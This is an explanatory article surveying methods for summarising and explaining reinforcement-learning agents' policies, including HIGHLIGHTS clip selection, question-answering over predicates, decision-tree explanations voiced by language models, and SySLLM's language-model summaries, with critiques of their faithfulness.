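# Behaviour summaries in language, and asking agents for demonstrations

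## Policies, and two ways of summarising what an agent does

A behaviour summary is a short account of how an artificial agent acts across many situations, made up of either sentences or recordings selected from many hours of running. People need such accounts because the rule behind the agent's behaviour is usually a neural network, and they can't tell what the agent does by reading the network's numbers. A summary can help a surgeon learn a surgical robot's habits before working beside it, a buyer choose between two voice assistants, or a user decide how much an agent may do on its own (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019, *Summarizing agent strategies*).

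Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, acts and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent so that its total reward rises. This produces a way of acting that no programmer wrote down, so someone has to find out what it is.

### An agent that has to open a door

MiniGrid is an open-source collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. In Unlock, one of these worlds, the agent stands in a room with a key on the floor and a locked door in the wall. It has to reach the key, pick it up, carry it to the door and open the door. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) explains that every object in MiniGrid has a colour and that a key unlocks a door of the same colour.

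At each step the agent receives an observation, which is the part of the grid within its view. In the standard version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Unlock* page, the view is seven squares by seven, and three numbers describe each square: the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The agent then takes one action. It can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, or toggle, which opens the door. The page marks picking up as unused, apparently by mistake, since the agent needs the key. Opening the door ends the run and earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). Running out of steps earns zero. With a limit of 70 steps, opening the door at step 20 earns 0.74, and opening it at step 60 earns 0.23.

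An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. It is a function π: O → Δ(A), where O is the set of observations, A is the set of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over A. For each observation, the policy gives every action a probability. If the key is on the square straight ahead, a good policy might give "pick up" 0.97 and divide the remaining 0.03 among the other five actions. A trajectory, (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …), records what the agent observed, what it did and what reward it received at each step of one run. A clip is a short stretch of a trajectory that a person watches as video or reads as a transcript. A demonstration is behaviour shown to a person to teach them what the agent does.

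In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) trained two agents for Unlock that differ in how much of the room they can see, and compared them with a third that acts at random. Over 500 runs, the agents performed as follows.

| Agent | View | Runs that succeed | Mean steps per run | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 7 × 7 squares | 93% | 20.25 | 0.73 |
| Short-sighted | 3 × 3 squares | 77% | 44.43 | 0.41 |
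| Random | makes no use of it | 0% | 70.00 | 0.00 |

These figures rank the agents but give little idea of how each one behaves. About 7% of the goal-directed agent's runs fail, and each failed run lasts all 70 steps, so its successful runs must average 16 or 17 steps. Someone who watched a few typical successes would not guess that the agent sometimes spends 70 steps without succeeding. The table also doesn't show what goes wrong in the failed runs. The agent might never find the key, or it might carry the key but miss the door.

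### Why nobody can read the policy out

The network itself can't be understood by reading its weights, even though it is tiny by current standards, because no single weight corresponds to anything like "go to the key first". *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, gives the network's size: 2,835 numbers go in, pass through two layers of 64 units each, and produce six probabilities. That makes about 186,000 weights.

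The other obvious approach is to ignore the network and list what the agent does in every situation. Suppose the room measures four squares by four, the door can sit at any of four places in one wall, and the key and door share one of six colours. The agent can stand on 16 squares and face four ways, and the key can lie on any of the other 15 squares. That makes 16 × 4 × 15 × 4 × 6 = 23,040 situations, not counting those in which the agent holds the key, and each comes with six probabilities. A person who read the whole list would still have to find the pattern in it. For a self-driving car, nobody could write the list, because each situation includes speed, weather, road surface and the distances to everything nearby. Amir and colleagues add that an experienced driver will never have considered many of these situations, such as a tyre exploding on the next car.

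People want to know what the agent usually does, where it fails, and what it would do in a new situation, such as a room with a second key of the wrong colour on the floor. The last of these is the most demanding, and it gives researchers a way to test a summary. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed people a summary of an agent and then asked them to predict its actions in situations that the summary had left out. People who predict these actions well have learned something about the policy beyond what they remember from the recordings.

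### One decision or the whole policy, clips or sentences

An explanation of an agent can be local, covering one decision, such as why the agent turned left at a certain point, or global, covering how the agent acts in general. Amir and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation would explain why the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, whereas a global one would show patients in various conditions and the treatment the agent would assign to each. Local explanations normally come after the decision, while global ones are useful beforehand, when the clinician still has to decide whether to rely on the agent.

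A collection of local explanations is not a global explanation, though it is easy to mistake it for one. Suppose the Unlock agent turns left, and the explanation is that the key was on the left. That may be true, but we still wouldn't know whether the agent always heads for the key as soon as it comes into view, or what the agent does when no key is in view, which could be when most of its failures happen.

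A behaviour summary is a global explanation, and there are two ways of making one. Admoni and colleagues call them extractive and abstractive, terms also used for summaries of text. An extractive summary consists of pieces of the original, which for an agent are clips from its trajectories. An abstractive summary consists of new sentences about the original, such as "the agent turns towards the key as soon as it sees it". Their own system, SySLLM, uses a language model to write such sentences from captioned runs.

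A clip shows what the agent actually did, but viewers have to generalise from it themselves, and they do so in different ways. Suppose a clip shows the agent turning left towards a key. One viewer may remember the picture and expect a left turn whenever the room looks similar. Another may conclude that the agent is after the key and expect a right turn when the key is on the right. Lage and colleagues modelled both ways of generalising in software, the first as imitation learning (copy the action from the most similar situation) and the second as inverse reinforcement learning (infer what the agent gets rewarded for, then work out what it would do). In simulations with a grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment, these simulated viewers generally predicted the agent's actions best when the examples had been chosen to suit their way of generalising. A study with 147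 people, also by Lage and colleagues, suggests that people generalise differently in different settings.

A sentence can state a general pattern in an agent's behaviour, so the reader doesn't have to infer it. But the stated pattern may be wrong, and a sentence, unlike a clip, can describe something that never happened.

### HIGHLIGHTS, the standard clip summary

Since nobody can watch everything an agent does, the quality of an extractive summary depends on the choice of clips. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced the method that later work most often uses for comparison, which shows the moments when the choice of action matters most.

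To find those moments, HIGHLIGHTS uses action values, which reinforcement-learning researchers write Q(s,a). The value Q(s,a) is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. The importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action available in it:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

In an invented grid world with larger rewards than MiniGrid's, suppose the agent is in an open corridor. Moving forward has a value of 5.0 and turning aside has a value of 4.8, because the agent only loses a little time. The importance is 5.0 − 4.8 = 0.2. On a square beside lava, moving along the safe path has a value of 5.0 and stepping into the lava has a value of −10, so the importance is 5.0 − (−10) = 15. A summary with space for only one of these clips would show the agent beside the lava.

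MiniGrid's actual numbers are smaller. According to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), rewards lie between zero and one, and lava ends the run with zero. The ranking is the same, because a fatal step can lose most of the reward, while a wasted step loses 0.9 ÷ 70, or about 0.013, when the limit is 70 steps. But Unlock has no lava. A wrong turn there wastes two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, which reduces the reward by less than 0.03. For an agent that plays well, nearly every moment in Unlock should therefore have a similar, low importance, so the measure does little to distinguish them. It is better suited to worlds in which some mistakes lose a large share of the reward.

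The program runs the agent in simulation and computes I(s) at every step. It keeps a fixed number of clips. When a new situation is more important than the least important one kept, its clip replaces that one. Each clip includes the steps around the important moment, because a single frame is hard to understand out of context. Amir and Amir kept five clips of 40 steps each from 50 simulated games, and made the program wait 50 steps after each choice so that clips would not overlap.

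This procedure can choose clips that are too alike. If the five most important moments are all brushes with lava, the viewer sees nothing else. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV first finds the clip in the collection whose situation most resembles the new one, and the new clip may replace only that clip. Suppose the collection holds a lava clip of importance 15 and a clip of the agent at a door, of importance 3, and the agent then has a second lava moment of importance 14. The basic method compares 14 with 3 and replaces the door clip. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares 14 with 15, rejects the new clip and keeps the door clip. Somebody has to define how similar two situations are, which is easy when a list of numbers describes each situation and harder otherwise.

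Amir and Amir tested both methods on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, with average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and earned a small bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were about twelve times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with randomly chosen clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, the advantage over random clips was clearer, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also beat the basic method on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents.

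The clips from the start of play did worst when viewers compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and viewers concluded that it was about to lose, so the clips misled them despite being genuine recordings. Viewers' confidence didn't reliably reflect how well they chose, either. For the pair of agents on which HIGHLIGHTS clearly improved people's choices over random clips, it left their confidence unchanged. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they cannot know what it leaves out.

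The importance measure counts the worst available action even if the agent would never take it, so in a world with many actions almost every situation may look important. It also relies on the agent's own estimates. If a badly trained agent on the square beside the lava valued stepping in at 4.9 instead of −10, the importance would fall to 0.1, and the summary would omit the clip that a buyer most needs to see. The summary also doesn't show how often a moment occurs, so a viewer can't distinguish a rare escape from an everyday one.

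A summary is faithful if it leads a person to expect what the agent really does, across the situations it meets and in roughly the right proportions. A summary is convincing if the person believes it, and a striking clip or a fluent paragraph can be convincing whether or not it is faithful. The gap between the two can be wider for written summaries, because a language model can write a plausible account of a strategy that the agent does not have.

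Clips have another problem that better selection does not solve. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024), in *ASQ-IT*, a system that finds clips on request, point out that with HIGHLIGHTS and similar methods the designer decides what is worth showing and the viewer has no say. Someone who wonders what the Unlock agent does when it is facing away from the key may never be shown that moment. This raises two questions. The first is how much of its behaviour the agent, or a program that has its recordings, can describe in words, and whether the description is true. The second is whether we can ask, in words, to be shown the behaviour we want to see.

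## Answering a person's questions about a policy in words

A person can find out when an agent does something by asking a program that can search the agent's behaviour. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built such a program for robots that work alongside people. The program answers in a sentence, so a co-worker doesn't have to read the robot's code, which may not explain much if the robot learned its policy.

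The program accepts three kinds of question: when the robot takes a given action, why it didn't take a given action, and what it does in a given situation. The person fills in the action or situation using terms the program already has. Later systems such as TalkToAgent use a language model to interpret questions that people ask in their own words.

### From recorded situations to a sentence

Suppose we want to know when the Unlock agent toggles the door, and suppose that this version of the agent also runs on a battery. The program needs a vocabulary of predicates, which are yes-or-no features of a situation that have a name in words. We give it three:

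- K: the agent holds the key
- D: the door is straight ahead
- B: the battery is low

For each predicate, a programmer has to write a test that a computer can run and a phrase that expresses the predicate. According to Amitai and colleagues, Hayes and Shah's system learns both the agent's policy and the workings of its world from demonstrations that a programmer has annotated, which requires access to the agent's code.

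To answer the question, the program first collects every situation s in which the agent toggles, {s : π(s) = toggle}. It then runs the three tests on each of them. However many situations there are, the tests can give only 2³ = 8 different combinations of answers. Say the agent toggles in exactly two of these combinations, the two in which it holds the key and faces the door. Written with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the description is

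(K ∧ D ∧ ¬B) ∨ (K ∧ D ∧ B)

This is correct, but it would make a clumsy sentence. The two halves differ only in the battery, so the battery makes no difference and the program can drop it, leaving K ∧ D. The general rule is (X ∧ B) ∨ (X ∧ ¬B) = X. A standard procedure, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, applies this rule repeatedly until no more terms can be merged, then picks the smallest set of merged terms that covers every case. The program then puts the phrases for K and D into a sentence template to produce the answer "I toggle the door when I hold the key and face the door".

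The program answers a question about what the agent does in a situation by running the same steps in the other direction. It turns the person's phrases into predicates, finds the situations that match and lists the actions the agent takes there.

To answer "Why didn't you?", the program looks for the nearest situations in which the agent does toggle, and reports how they differ from the present one. Suppose the agent faces the door with a charged battery but without the key, and turns left. The difference is K, so the answer is "because I am not holding the key".

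### Short answers and exact answers

Now suppose that when its battery is low, the agent also toggles the door without the key, which achieves nothing. It now toggles in three combinations, described exactly by (K ∧ D) ∨ (D ∧ B), or equivalently D ∧ (K ∨ B). The program can give any of three answers.

| "I toggle the door when..." | Toggling cases covered | Cases wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| I hold the key and face the door | 2 of 3 | none |
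| I face the door | 3 of 3 | 1 (no key, battery charged) |
| I face the door and either hold the key or have a low battery | 3 of 3 | none |

Both short answers are wrong in some situations. One leaves out the bad habit, and the other implies that the agent toggles whenever it sees the door. A single exception makes the exact answer nearly twice as long as the first one, and a real policy may have hundreds of exceptions.

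Counting combinations also ignores how often each one happens. If the recordings contain 1,000 toggles, 990 with the key and ten without, the first answer covers 99% of them. Amitai and colleagues describe Hayes and Shah's expression as one that covers most of the relevant situations, and a program that covers only most of them would leave out the ten. A buyer may most need to hear about those ten, since a robot with a nearly flat battery is wasting power on a door it can't open. The program could at least add "in 990 of 1,000 cases" to its answer, so that the reader would know there are exceptions.

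The exception also affects the answer to "why didn't you?" When the agent faces the door with no key and a charged battery, it would have toggled if it had been holding the key or if its battery had been low. "Because I am not holding the key" and "because my battery is not low" are therefore equally true. If a program gives only the first reason, its answer will sound sensible but hide the fault.

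The problem is worse when the vocabulary lacks the predicate that matters. Without a predicate for the battery, the program would record that the agent sometimes toggles and sometimes doesn't when it faces the door without the key. No combination of K and D describes that exactly, so the best possible answer would be "sometimes". Adding predicates helps, but 20 predicates give over a million combinations, and each extra one can make the answers longer.

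People can give up on long answers. *Why? Why not? When?* (2021) compared PolicyExplainer, a visual interface for asking questions about an agent, with what it calls state-of-the-art text explanations. The study was meant to compare how long participants took with each, but several abandoned the text for all three question types because they found it too wordy and hard to understand. Participants also rated the visual explanations as taking much less effort to understand. These results show which version people found easier, but not whether they came away with a correct idea of the agent.

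Hayes and Shah say in their abstract that the system helps non-experts find faults. This is plausible, but Amitai and colleagues note that Hayes and Shah demonstrated it on example cases, not in a user study.

Later work applied the same three question types to teams of robots and did test the explanations on people. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had participants use the explanations to answer multiple-choice questions about simulated search-and-rescue robots, and paid a bonus for correct answers. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used a similar test with 12 questions per person, half with explanations from a new method and half with explanations from a baseline. Participants got significantly more right with the new method on all three question types. The baseline described each agent without mentioning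 what the others were doing. This looks like the missing-predicate problem again, because a description can't explain that one robot is waiting for another if the vocabulary has no term for the other robot.

### Pausing Super Mario to ask why

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let people question a single decision by an agent that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. The user watches the agent play, pauses at a puzzling moment and asks either why it did what it did or why it didn't take some other action, chosen from a menu. The user then gets a local explanation, which covers only that decision.

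The program assembles the answer from several calculations. It gathers situations that the agent values within 5% of the present one and names the two features that most often accompany the chosen action there. It converts the agent's estimate of the danger into words, so that a probability above 0.9 becomes "certain" and one between 0.25 and 0.45 becomes "probably not". To name a goal, it simulates the next two seconds of play and reports which part of the reward grew most, such as the part for killing an enemy. Then it compares the chosen action with an alternative. For a "why didn't" question, it also searches for a change in the situation that would have led the agent to take the action the user suggested.

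One of the agent's faults was that it ran into enemies whenever coins were overhead. The program's explanation for running right was that this was certain to be safe and would make progress through the level, while jumping would make no progress. According to the same explanation, the agent would have jumped if a certain nearby square had held a pipe.

Running right was not safe, so the explanation was false about the game. But the program had taken "certain" from the agent's own estimates of what follows each action, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi believe that errors in those estimates caused this fault. The explanation therefore described the agent accurately, and it was useful because it pointed to the mistake. Someone who judged explanations by whether they sounded right about the game would have rejected it.

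Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning tried the system, although eight had a background in computer science. They had to repair an agent that failed at three points in a level designed to be hard for it. They repaired it by editing the explanation, choosing a better action, a goal and the features that should trigger it. Twelve got the agent through the level, and fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. Nine preferred to ask only "why didn't" questions, which let them compare the agent's choice with their own.

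Every participant had both the explanations and the repair tool, so we can't tell from the study how much the explanations contributed. Someone might have fixed the agent by trial and error with the menus alone. The user also has to find the right moment to ask about. Most participants said it was very important to find the exact frame where the trouble started, and Amitai and colleagues point out that this could mean scanning a very long video.

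### A decision tree that a language model puts into words

Someone has to write templates in advance, and the sentences they produce are stiff. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead use a large language model to write the sentences. They give it a simplified copy of the policy to keep it from inventing a strategy for the agent.

The copy is a decision tree, a series of tests that ends in an action. A tree for the Unlock agent might first test whether the door is ahead. If it is, the tree tests whether the agent holds the key, and if so the action is "toggle". The program chooses the tree π̂ that makes the fewest or least serious errors in copying the agent:

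π̂ = argmin E[L(s, a, π)]

Here π ranges over the permitted trees, s and a are a situation and the agent's action in it, L is the penalty when the tree gets the action wrong, and E is the average. A tree trained only on recordings of the agent can make one small mistake and reach situations that the agent never visited, where it has nothing to copy. So the program uses a method called DAgger, which lets the tree act, looks up what the agent would have done in the situations the tree reached, adds those situations and actions to the training data, and fits the tree again.

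To explain a decision, the program follows the tree from the top to the action and lists the tests along the way, which form the decision path. The language model receives a description of the world, a note on how to read a path, a few worked examples, and then the path and the action to explain.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues the victims underneath. The robots followed one of three policies. In Rescue, they dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them. In Search, they explored every room first. In Fixed, they moved in a set pattern and ignored everything. A move east by the engineer may fit both Rescue and Search, but a reader can tell the two apart from the decision path. Under Search, the path mostly tests whether rooms are still unexplored, and under Rescue it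 tests for rubble.

The experiment compared explanations that GPT-4 wrote from a decision path, from a sample of recorded situations and actions, and with no information about the policy. A human expert checked whether each explanation identified the robot's overall strategy. "Ambiguous" moments are those that fit both Search and Rescue. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

| Robot's policy | From a decision path | From sampled recordings | From neither |
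|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous moments | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous moments | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

With no information about the policy, GPT-4 assumed that a robot in a rescue task was trying to rescue people. It was right 70% of the time when the assumption was true and never when it was false. Sampled recordings did little to change the assumption, even though they were evidence of what the robot did.

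Hallucinations, meaning invented facts or faulty reasoning, followed a similar pattern. They appeared in 0 to 15% of explanations written from a decision path, depending on the policy and type of situation, and in 12 to 60% of those written with no information about the policy. Sampled recordings sometimes raised the rate. For the Fixed policy, it was 57% with recordings and 30% without, apparently because GPT-4 wrote more cautiously when it had no information about the policy.

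Explanations based on the path were less accurate about where the robot was going. For Search robots with a distant goal, only 25% of them named the right destination. When the robot was one step away, 70% did, compared with 95% of explanations based on sampled recordings. So a reader could correctly learn that the robot was exploring but still expect it to go to the wrong room.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same accuracy figures for these policies, so the later paper doesn't confirm them independently. It adds tests with two other game worlds and three other language models. In those tests, another language model ranked the explanations against a known correct answer and usually put those based on decision paths first.

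### What readers learned, and what they liked

In the 2023 study, 40 people compared pairs of explanations and said which was more helpful, giving 1,106 answers. They preferred explanations from decision paths both to those from sampled recordings and to a template version of the path. They did not prefer a human expert's explanations to those from decision paths. About half of the explanations from sampled recordings contained a hallucination. Participants could see what the robot did next, so they had a chance to check what they read, but hallucinations made no significant difference to their choices.

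The 2025 study tested whether explanations helped people predict a robot's behaviour. Twenty-nine university students watched a robot and predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again. The path-based explanations were compared with no explanation, an explanation from sampled recordings, and the template version of the path. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4, 14 and 18 times as high with the path-based explanations as in these three conditions, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which ratio belongs to which comparison. All three ratios are statistically significant. Predictions with the path-based explanations did not differ significantly from those with the expert's explanations, but in only 16 cases did one explanation lead to a correct prediction and the other not, which is too few to establish that the two are equally good.

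Readers' approval is a poor check on whether an explanation is faithful. The same participants liked explanations from sampled recordings about as much as those from decision paths, although they made far worse predictions with the explanations from recordings. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't match the robot's strategy but had rated it just as highly because it could have been true of another policy. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark false statements, the marks weren't significantly related to the actual hallucinations.

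Prediction is a better check, but it isn't perfect. The researchers also had GPT-4 predict the robot's next action from GPT-4's own explanation. For the Fixed policy, GPT-4 predicted correctly 65% of the time when given sampled recordings, because it had noticed that the robot moved north and south, but it never identified why. When given the decision path, it recognised the strategy 80% of the time but predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time, because the path doesn't contain the rest of the robot's route.

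The 2023 paper also gave ten people a chat window in which they could ask the language model follow-up questions for five minutes. They found this unhelpful when the robot was rescuing, as they had expected, but unexpectedly helpful when it was searching. Many asked what the robot would do if some feature were different. Answers to such questions deserve some caution, because a decision path holds only the tests on one route through the tree. If the different feature changes the result of one of those tests, the robot leaves that route, and the language model has to guess what lies on the other branch. The program could avoid the guess by running the tree, or preferably the agent, in the altered situation.

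### When the tree and the agent differ

The language model explains the tree rather than the agent itself. Suppose we restrict the tree for our faulty Unlock agent to two tests, whether the door is ahead and whether the agent holds the key. The tree will copy the agent well except when the agent faces the door with no key and a low battery. There, the agent toggles, but the tree chooses another action, such as turning left. If someone asks why the agent toggled, the language model will receive a list of tests and an action that doesn't follow from them, and it might well invent a connection. The program can at least detect this by checking whether the tree and the agent choose the same action, and decline to answer when they don't.

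A tree that gives the right action for a different reason from the agent's is harder to detect. Suppose the agent trained only in rooms with one key, which always matched the door. One tree might test whether there is a key ahead, and another whether there is a key of the door's colour ahead. Both would match the recordings perfectly, because they give different actions only in a room that also contains a key of the wrong colour. Finding out which explanation is right therefore requires putting the agent in such a room.

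Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, much as a rough idea of what a person or pet wants helps us predict what they will do. That seems right for a co-worker who needs to know whether the engineer will clear the rubble in front of it, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to use an agent in conditions it has never encountered.

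Their accuracy figures may also overstate how well the method works, because the robots in those experiments followed hand-written rules. This meant the researchers knew the right answer in advance, but a rule such as "explore every room first" should be much easier for a tree to copy than the behaviour of a neural network. The method also has trouble with raw images, because a tree needs individually meaningful inputs, such as whether a room contains rubble.

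### Rationalisation: the reasons a human would give

The methods so far try, with varying success, to describe the agent's policy. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) instead trained a neural network to give the explanation that a person would probably have given for the same action. They say that this explanation need not reflect how the agent decided.

Their test case was the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud, which gave 225 pairs of an action and the player's reason for it. The researchers used these to write a grammar that could generate many similar sentences, then trained a network to translate a situation and an action into such a sentence. Its output matched the right rule of the grammar 69 to 80% of the time, compared with 17 to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. These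 scores measure whether a sentence suits the situation, but not whether it gives the agent's reason, because the grammar came from human players.

In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues dropped the grammar and trained their system on people's own words. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it. The system produces sentences such as "I had to move back so that I do not fall off". Its inputs are the layout of the game, the frog's position, its last action and its remaining lives, but not the values by which the agent ranks its actions. Two agents with different policies would therefore get the same explanation whenever they made the same move in the same situation.

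One version of the 2019 system received only the seven-by-seven window around the frog, which is all a learning agent needs to play well. The other received the whole board. If an agent sees only the window, the whole-board version can mention a log the agent couldn't see, and that explanation cannot be the agent's reason. The whole-board version also gave longer, more detailed explanations, and participants tended to prefer detail when forming an idea of how the agent behaved.

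People like these explanations. In the 2017 study, 53 people watched three robots carry out the same task in identical ways. One gave human-sounding reasons, one announced its actions ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants most often ranked the robot that gave reasons first for satisfaction. One said that its explanations let them "get into" its mind, although the sentences came from a network trained on what human players had said. The 2019 studies also measured perceptions, such as confidence in the agent and how human the explanation seemed. These results show what makes an explanation pleasant to read, which may help people design one, but they give no reason to think that readers could predict the agent better. A language model that explains its own actions has also learned from many human explanations, so its account needs testing against what it does.

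## Describing a whole policy in a paragraph

Admoni and colleagues' system, SySLLM, turns recordings of many complete runs into a few hundred words about how the agent generally acts. The reader doesn't have to think of the right question, as they would with Hayes and Shah's program, and nobody has to simplify the policy into a decision tree first. But SySLLM relies on a language model to find patterns in a very long text, and the summary can include patterns that aren't there.

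### Turning runs into text

SySLLM uses two captioners, which are programs that turn observations and actions into text. They are C_obs: O → Σ* for observations and C_act: A → Σ* for actions, where Σ* is the set of all possible strings. For MiniGrid, Admoni and colleagues wrote both as fixed rules. The observation captioner lists the objects in view and their positions relative to the agent, with distances in squares. The action captioner turns each action into words such as "move forward".

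The program then runs the agent and stores one entry per step, with the run number, the step number, the two captions and the reward so far. An invented entry for Unlock might read: "Run 7, step 4. A yellow key is two squares ahead and one to the left. A locked yellow door is four squares ahead. Next action: move forward. Reward so far: 0." Admoni and colleagues recorded 50 runs of each MiniGrid agent, which at the average run lengths is about 1,000 entries for the goal-directed Unlock agent, 2,200 for the short-sighted one and 3,500 for the random one.

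GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, receives this record and a prompt that gives the agent's goal (to open the door), its six possible actions and the limit of 70 steps. The prompt also lists what to cover, including recurring patterns, success rates, differences between runs, and how far the agent can see. According to the 2025 version of Admoni and colleagues' paper, their first prompt only asked the model to describe the agent's behaviour, and the summaries were too generic. They got more specific ones by listing topics, requiring numbers and ruling out trivial statements.

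A detailed prompt also gives the model information that doesn't come from the runs. Before GPT-4 Turbo reads the first entry, it has read that the agent should open a door and may see only part of the grid. If the summary mentions these things, we can't tell whether the model found them in the record.

### Long records, and a choice among ten drafts

A language model can only read a limited amount of text at once. Call this limit κ. If the record D is no longer than κ, the model summarises it directly, which we can write as T = S(D). If it is longer, the program splits it into parts D₁, …, D_M that each fit, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise the summaries:

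T = S({S(D₁), …, S(D_M)})

If the combined summaries are still too long, the program repeats the procedure. Admoni and colleagues needed this for Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. Their trained agent's runs last 235 steps on average, and each caption includes the agent's possessions, its health and a map of its surroundings written out in words. The model summarised five runs separately and then combined the summaries.

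Summarising in stages can lose a pattern that is only noticeable across runs. Suppose the Crafter agent lets its food run low once in every run. That might look too minor to include in any of the five summaries, in which case it would be missing from the final stage's input.

*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that this kind of loss matters. In that study, a program learned written rules for an agent from records of the agent's runs. The agent's success rate was 3.75 percentage points higher when the rules came from step-by-step records than when they came from compact summaries. The rules advised the agent rather than describing it, but the comparison suggests that the summaries left out something useful.

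The model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, so SySLLM has it write ten summaries of the same record and picks one. An embedding model converts each summary Tᵢ into a list of numbers φ(Tᵢ), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program averages the ten lists and measures how far each summary lies from the average:

c = (φ(T₁) + … + φ(T₁₀)) ÷ 10

dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

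It then ranks the summaries by distance and takes the fifth closest, as a compromise between general and specific summaries. Admoni and colleagues found that summaries near the average tend to make general statements that would fit many situations, while those far from it include details specific to particular contexts.

This procedure compares the summaries only with one another, not with the record. If all ten contain the same mistake, the chosen one will too. If only one summary mentions that the agent sometimes fails, it may well be far from the average, in which case the program will discard it.

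### What the summaries get right and wrong

The summary of the goal-directed Unlock agent describes a pattern of "turning towards the nearest key or door once identified". It also puts successful runs at about 15 to 25 steps, which fits the average of 16 or 17 implied by the agent's results. The summary of the short-sighted agent is more informative. It describes a right-wall method, in which the agent moves forward until it meets an obstacle and then turns. A reader could not have guessed this from a success rate of 77%, but could check it against the recordings.

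GPT-4 Turbo described the random agent's behaviour as unstructured, writing that the agent toggled doors repeatedly and picked up keys only to drop them. This is the best evidence that the model uses the record of the agent's behaviour, because its prompt described an agent whose goal was to open the door. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 kept assuming that a robot in a rescue task was rescuing people even when sampled recordings of the robot showed otherwise.

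The full summary of the goal-directed agent, which Admoni and colleagues print in the 2025 version, also contains mistakes. It refers to 70 episodes, although the record held 50. The wrong number seems to come from the 70-step limit in the model's prompt.

More seriously, the summary never mentions a failed run, although the prompt asked for success rates, and it includes the claim that there is "no evidence of the agent being stuck". This agent fails in about 7% of its runs, so 50 runs should include three or four failures, each lasting the full 70 steps. If the recorded runs were typical, the chance that none of them failed is 0.93⁵⁰, or about 3%. The record therefore very probably included failures that the model left out. Someone deciding whether to use the agent would want to know about those failures more than anything in the summary.

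The word "nearest" is also doubtful. Unlock has one key and one door, so no run shows which of two keys the agent would choose. A reader could easily conclude from "nearest" that it would pick the closer one.

The main difference between the goal-directed and short-sighted agents is how far they can see, but the summaries hardly reflect it. Both describe the agent's decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision". The summary of the goal-directed agent even recommends expanding its view, although that agent already has the wider one. Both summaries probably include this claim because the prompt told the model to work out the agent's field of vision and warned that it might be partial.

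### Comparing the summaries with what experts wrote

To find out how accurate the summaries are, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who research reinforcement learning. Each watched a video of about 120 seconds per agent and wrote their own summary, following nearly the same instructions as the model. The researchers then broke all the summaries into single claims and matched them by hand. A full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and no match 0.

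Recall measures how much of an expert's summary the model's summary also covers. If an expert makes six claims, and the model's summary fully matches four and partly matches one, recall is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. Precision measures how many of the model's claims the experts supported. An expert might agree with a claim without having thought to write it down, so the researchers showed the experts the model's remaining claims and had them judge each one.

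| Agent | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, trained | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |

Over all eight agents, recall averages 0.840 and precision 0.839. Admoni and colleagues conclude that both are "consistently above 0.8", but five of the sixteen figures are below 0.8. The lowest is the recall of 0.687 for the goal-directed Unlock agent, and Dynamic Obstacles is below 0.8 on both measures. Without the two Crafter agents, average recall would be 0.81 and average precision 0.82.

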